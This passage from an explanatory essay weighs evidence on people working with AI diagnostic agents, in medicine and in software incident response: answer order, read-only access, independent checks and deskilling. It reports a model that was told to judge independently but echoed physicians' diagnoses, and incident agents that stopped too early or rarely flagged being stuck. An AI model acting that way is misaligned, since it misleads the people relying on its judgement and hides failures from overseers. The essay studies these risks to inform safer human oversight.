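| Evidence against | Pages stayed fast for eight minutes after the deployment | None found, but the records don't show what else was running |
| Fits both | The tax call takes 400 milliseconds | The tax call takes 400 milliseconds |
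| Not yet checked | Whether both machines are slow | Processor use by each program |

A suggested next step appears below the table: "Compare page times on the two machines. This takes about a minute and changes nothing. If both are slow, the new version becomes more likely. If only one is slow, list the programs running on it." All times and figures link to the queries that produced them.

The model still can't identify the reporting job, because it has no record of the job. But the suggested check would lead the engineer to the right machine, where the job would be at the top of the list of programs.

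The report gives no percentage because a small organization won't have enough past incidents to calibrate one. The column order should vary randomly between incidents so that analysts don't default to the left-hand column.

If the engineer wrote her own hypothesis in the box, the tool would add a third column with evidence for and against it, as Miller proposes. The tool should fill in the other two columns before it reads her hypothesis, because the tests with clinicians' reasoning showed that a person's guess can easily steer a model.

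Nobody has tested this combination, and the second column would be the hardest part to get right. If the model can't find a serious rival explanation, the tool should leave that column empty and show a note that none was found, because a weak rival could make the deployment look like a better explanation than it is.

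## Which working practices are judged safe, and on what evidence?

Of the practices in the table below, only the order in which the person and the model give their views has been tested in a randomized trial. The trial was in medicine, and the order made no clear difference to overall accuracy. The other practices are supported mostly by experience and argument.

| Practice | Who recommends it | Basis |
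|---|---|---|
| Person and model answer in a fixed order | Medical researchers | One randomized trial and smaller studies, with mixed results |
| Read-only access for the agent | Researchers and engineers who built such tools | Design choice and interviews |
| Independent check before a repair | Practitioners, vendors and researchers | Experience, and experiments showing that wrong advice does harm |
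| Named person who owns the conclusion | A writer on medical ethics | Argument |
| Rule for dropping a hypothesis | Nobody in particular, but it follows from research on anchoring | Argument |
| Agent responds first and calls people when stuck | Boris Tane, whose company is built on the idea | Argument |
| Joint tests of people and AI before deployment | Ohio State researchers | One experiment showing why such tests are needed |

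### Who should go first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared having the model answer first with having the physician answer first, among 70 US physicians. They set up a version of GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its answer with the physician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. The model answered first for 27 physicians. The other 43 wrote their own answers using ordinary references, pasted them in with the case, read the model's response, and then revised or kept their answers.

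Each participant had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

Physicians scored 85% on average when the model went first and 82% when it went second. The adjusted difference was 3.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points or more. The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts an incident team would care about most. This was a secondary result, so it deserves some caution.

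This result counts against the advice to commit to a view first. However, the model in this trial was usually right, scoring between 87% and 90% on its own, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The order should matter most when the model is wrong, and the researchers neither planted errors nor reported those cases separately. The result may therefore not apply to an engineer whose agent is wrong more than a third of the time, as SREGym's best agent was with realistic noise.

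The second opinion also wasn't independent. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. This resembles the steering that Lopez and colleagues measured in simulated consultations. The trial therefore compared an independent opinion with one that often repeated the physician's diagnoses, which may explain why having the model go second looked slightly worse.

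The evidence is mixed on whether making a judgment before seeing the AI's makes people more independent of it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians gained about the same accuracy whether they made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's evidence or used the AI throughout, but those who diagnosed first ended up agreeing with it more. By contrast, the earlier finding was that radiologists who judged first used the AI's advice less.

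*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing 19 veterinary radiologists the AI's findings from the start with showing them only after the radiologists had made a provisional judgement. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but they gained little from it because they also followed its mistakes. Both orders took about the same time.

An engineer might still write down her own hypothesis before reading the report, because without that record her team can't tell whether the report corrected or misled her. These accuracy scores don't capture that benefit. Such records from the second-opinion group in Everett and colleagues' trial showed that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

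### Good advice that brings little benefit

People can also do worse by using a good model too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned half of 50 physicians to have access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (−4 to 8). The model alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%, which after adjustment was 16 points above the physicians without it (2 to 30).

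This may be under-reliance, but the trial didn't record whether physicians saw the right answer and rejected it. They wrote their own prompts, so some may never have got the model's best answer. The distinction matters because physicians who reject good advice need better reasons to trust it, while those who never receive it need a better interface.

Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, but had physicians paste in the whole case and wrote the model's instructions for them:

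| Arrangement | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use of a chatbot (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Model second (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |
| Model first (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 85% | 87–90% |

When physicians used the model freely, they closed about a ninth of the gap between their performance and the model's. They closed roughly half of it when the model answered second, and at least two thirds when it answered first. This suggests that how physicians used the chatbot explains much of the benefit missing in 2024. But the physicians in the later trial also had more experience with language models, which may account for part of the improvement.

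The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the model second, so some of their improvement could come from looking at the case again. The model-first comparison doesn't have this problem, because a different group of physicians provided the baseline.

Both groups scored lower on average than the model working alone, but the researchers graded only 30 of the model's answers and the difference was not significant. The trial gives no evidence that the physicians improved the model's accuracy, and it can't rule out that they slightly reduced it.

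Reviews that combine many studies find that clinicians are, on average, slightly more accurate with a language model's help than without it. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel) covers 15 studies, published up to June 2025, of 498 physicians. The help improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a physician from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

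In their review *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using a model didn't consistently do better than the model alone. Using a model improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26% to 36% of these documents contained factual errors. The three studies that measured time showed no overall saving. In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) cite this review and another from 2026, and note that the benefits vary by model and type of case and that publication bias is a substantial risk.

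The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A team that adds an agent to its on-call rota should therefore expect to improve on its engineers' record, but shouldn't assume the combination will beat the agent alone.

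The gains may be larger for people who know little about the problem. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one. In one case, no student without the model got the diagnosis right. An engineer paged about a system she has never worked on may be more like those students than like an experienced physician.

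Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases. One exception is a trial with over 9,600 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, described in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The tool improved clinicians' decisions, and the researchers judged it safe, but patients' short-term outcomes didn't change significantly. Similarly, better diagnoses might not shorten outages if teams can usually restore service without them.

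### Limits on what the agent can do

An agent with read-only access, such as ARGUS, can query telemetry but can't change the system, so it can't cause a second failure while an engineer investigates the first. ARGUS's recommended fixes were less reliable than its diagnoses, which supports the restriction. An engineer can ignore a bad suggestion, but she may not be able to recover data that an agent has deleted.

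SREGym's agents sometimes recovered from a wrong diagnosis by trying a repair, seeing it fail and trying something else, which a read-only agent can't do. A team could instead let the agent prepare a change for an engineer to approve, but approval helps only if the engineer checks the change. I know of no study that compares incidents handled with and without the read-only restriction, so the people who call it safe are relying on judgement.

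Read-only access also doesn't stop an engineer from carrying out the agent's bad advice herself, which is the reason to require an independent check before a repair.

A check is independent if its result doesn't depend on the report being right. Rerunning the query behind the slow tax call would only confirm that the call is slow, while comparing the two checkout machines could prove the report wrong.

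Asking a colleague may not be an independent check either, particularly if the colleague has already heard the agent's conclusion. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. An engineer who passes on the agent's hypothesis as her own could therefore mislead a colleague as much as the agent would. The result also suggests that much of the harm from wrong advice isn't specific to AI.

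The check should include things the report didn't flag. In another study Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But an engineer could make the same mistake by not checking the database because the agent's report didn't mention it.

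Google's advice to restore service first still makes sense when the action is easy to reverse, such as sending traffic to another data centre. Requiring proof of the cause before any repair would needlessly prolong outages. The team can record the action as an attempt to restore service and keep looking for the cause. Deleting data or rebuilding a database should require a check first, because a mistake could do more damage than the original failure.

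### Who owns the conclusion, and when to drop it

Sánchez also cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation without relying on the fact that the AI made it, and that they record that justification. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

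For an incident team, this would mean naming one engineer next to the stated cause, with a sentence on what she checked, such as "Only one machine was slow, so I rejected the deployment explanation." If the cause turns out to be wrong, colleagues can see where the reasoning failed. Palcuie's team has a related rule that a person must resolve each uncertainty the model flags in an incident review.

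Making an engineer the owner of a report could easily become a way to assign blame. An engineer who has two minutes to approve a report at three in the morning can't really take responsibility for it. Sánchez notes a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. The owner therefore needs enough time to run a check and the authority to write "cause unknown".

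The team should also decide in advance what would make it give up on a hypothesis, because both the models and the programmers in earlier experiments sometimes stuck with an idea after the evidence had gone against it. The team could write down which test result would count against the hypothesis and how long to spend looking for support.

A calculation shows why a time limit can work. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a 60% chance of being right. Engineers confirm 80% of correct hypotheses within 15 minutes, and never confirm a wrong one. If 15 minutes pass without confirmation, the chance that it is right becomes:

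(0.60 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 1) = 0.12 / 0.52 ≈ 23%

The hypothesis has gone from likely to unlikely, even though the engineer hasn't found anything that contradicts it, so she should spend most of her effort on other explanations. If the evidence she needs is slow to arrive, the time limit should be longer. These numbers are invented, and a team would have to estimate its own.

### Should the agent respond first?

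Tane wants agents to investigate every incident and page a person only when the agents are stuck. There is a reasonable case for this. An agent can start within seconds, and engineers would get more sleep and have evidence to work from when they were paged.

Some doctors make a similar argument. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes a *JAMA* article by Emanuel and others, which argues that a supervising physician may sometimes make an accurate model's decisions worse. Emanuel and others cite the gap in Goh and colleagues' trial, and expect AI to handle some clinical work autonomously by 2030. Two of the article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, and Tane also has a company to promote. Their arguments could still be right, but the medical evidence comes mostly from written cases in which someone had already collected the relevant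 facts.

Under Tane's proposal, an agent has to be accurate and also detect when it is stuck. Suppose it handles 100 incidents and is right in 63 of them, about the rate for SREGym's best agent with noise. If it detects half of its 37 failures, it will page someone for about 18 and treat the other 19 as solved, so nobody will be looking for the real cause of those. Some of the repairs may work anyway, which would hide the mistake until the failure came back.

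Agents don't seem good at recognizing this. The SREGym agents tended to stop too early, and *JustDiag!* rarely marked an incident as stalled. An engineer could catch some mistakes by reviewing closed incidents the next morning, but by then a bad repair could have done hours of damage.

The engineer John Allspaw wrote in a 2012 Kitchen Soap post that outages can have several necessary causes. The post wasn't about AI agents, but it suggests another reason for caution, which is that an agent can find one real cause, close the incident, and leave the other causes in place. Hochstein also worries that agents could complicate an outage by trying to repair it. Like Tane's case for agents, these objections are arguments rather than trial results.

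The disagreement matters less if the agent can't change anything and the engineer is paged when the agent starts. She would arrive a few minutes later to find the evidence collected, and could still investigate for herself. But she would lose the uninterrupted sleep that Tane's proposal offers. A team might reasonably accept more autonomy for frequent, familiar alerts with reversible repairs, provided its own records show that the agent is reliable on those alerts.

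### Losing practice

Even an agent that always detected when it was stuck would change what engineers get to practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. Operators must take over when something unusual happens, but they have lost the routine work that kept them skilled. Bainbridge concluded that highly reliable automation may require more investment in training people.

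Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, make much the same argument about doctors. They say AI performs reliably only on common conditions, so automating routine diagnoses leaves clinicians with the rare and difficult ones. They also expect clinicians to become complacent and lose expertise quickly. Their paper is a perspective and doesn't measure this loss.

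The eight engineers on the Amazon Web Services team had 232 tickets in 17 weeks, or 29 each. If an agent had closed 80% of them on its own, each engineer would have had about six, and those would have been harder than average. A new engineer would have seen few of the ordinary failures from which people learn how a system behaves.

The best direct evidence that people lose skill is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell after AI became routine. The study compared the three months before that change with the three months after, and covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors in Poland. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. Sánchez's search found no other direct study of this kind in medicine.

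Nobody appears to have measured such a loss among incident responders. A team could do so by having its engineers diagnose a few recorded failures without the agent every few months, and comparing their results with those of a team that doesn't use an agent. The exercise would also give the engineers some of the practice they miss when they use the agent. But Bainbridge pointed out that designers can't simulate faults they haven't thought of, so drills might maintain people's skill only at diagnosing failures someone expected.

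Losing the skill might also be acceptable, depending on how often people still need it. Engineers have forgotten plenty of skills that better tools made unnecessary, and they could spend the time saved on repetitive alerts fixing the causes. But if the agent fails mainly on unfamiliar faults, as the benchmarks suggest, people will still need the skill when the stakes are high.

### Testing people and the tool together

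Morey, Rayo and Woods, the Ohio State researchers, propose two minimum requirements for AI in safety-critical work. An organization should measure how people perform with the AI, and it should test them on difficult cases where the AI does well, where it does moderately well and where it does badly. Testing the AI alone wouldn't have revealed that nurses did worse with its misleading predictions than without help, and testing the nurses only on cases where the AI did well would have made the tool look very helpful.

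An incident team could run a small version of this test. It would first run the agent on a few dozen past failures with well-established causes and sort its reports by quality. A good report names the right cause, a mediocre one might name the right service but the wrong fault, and a bad one leads the reader away from the right service. The bad reports should include at least one in which the agent said nothing was wrong. The mistakes should all be the agent's own, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot.

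The team would then choose two failures of each kind, six in all, and recreate the telemetry so that engineers could run their own queries. Twelve engineers who hadn't worked on those incidents would each diagnose all six, with the agent's report for one failure of each kind and without it for the other. Half the engineers would get reports for one set of three failures and half for the other three, so that an easy failure wouldn't favour either condition. The engineers wouldn't know which reports were bad. The team would record each engineer's diagnosis, confidence, time and intended repair.

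Suppose the test gives the following results, and that the team estimates how common each kind of report is from the agent's record on past incidents:

| Report | Change in engineers' success | Share on familiar failures | Share on new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +30 points | 60% | 35% |
| Mediocre | No change | 15% | 15% |
| Bad | −30 points | 25% | 50% |
| **Average effect** | | **+10.5 points** | **−4.5 points** |

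Before investigating, an engineer can often tell whether an alert is familiar, but not whether a report is good. Based on these invented numbers, the team might show the agent's hypotheses automatically for familiar alerts, and show only the evidence the agent collected for new ones.

A test this small can detect only large effects. With 12 attempts per condition for each kind of report, a fall from six correct diagnoses to two could be due to chance. To detect smaller effects, several companies could pool their results, or one team could repeat the exercise with new failures. A team should repeat it anyway when it changes the model, since a new model will make different mistakes.

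The team should set its conditions for deployment before it sees the results. For example, it might refuse to show hypotheses for any kind of failure where bad reports led engineers to choose a destructive repair, whatever the average benefit. The Ohio State experiment is a good reason to run such tests, but nobody has shown that organizations that run them make fewer serious mistakes.
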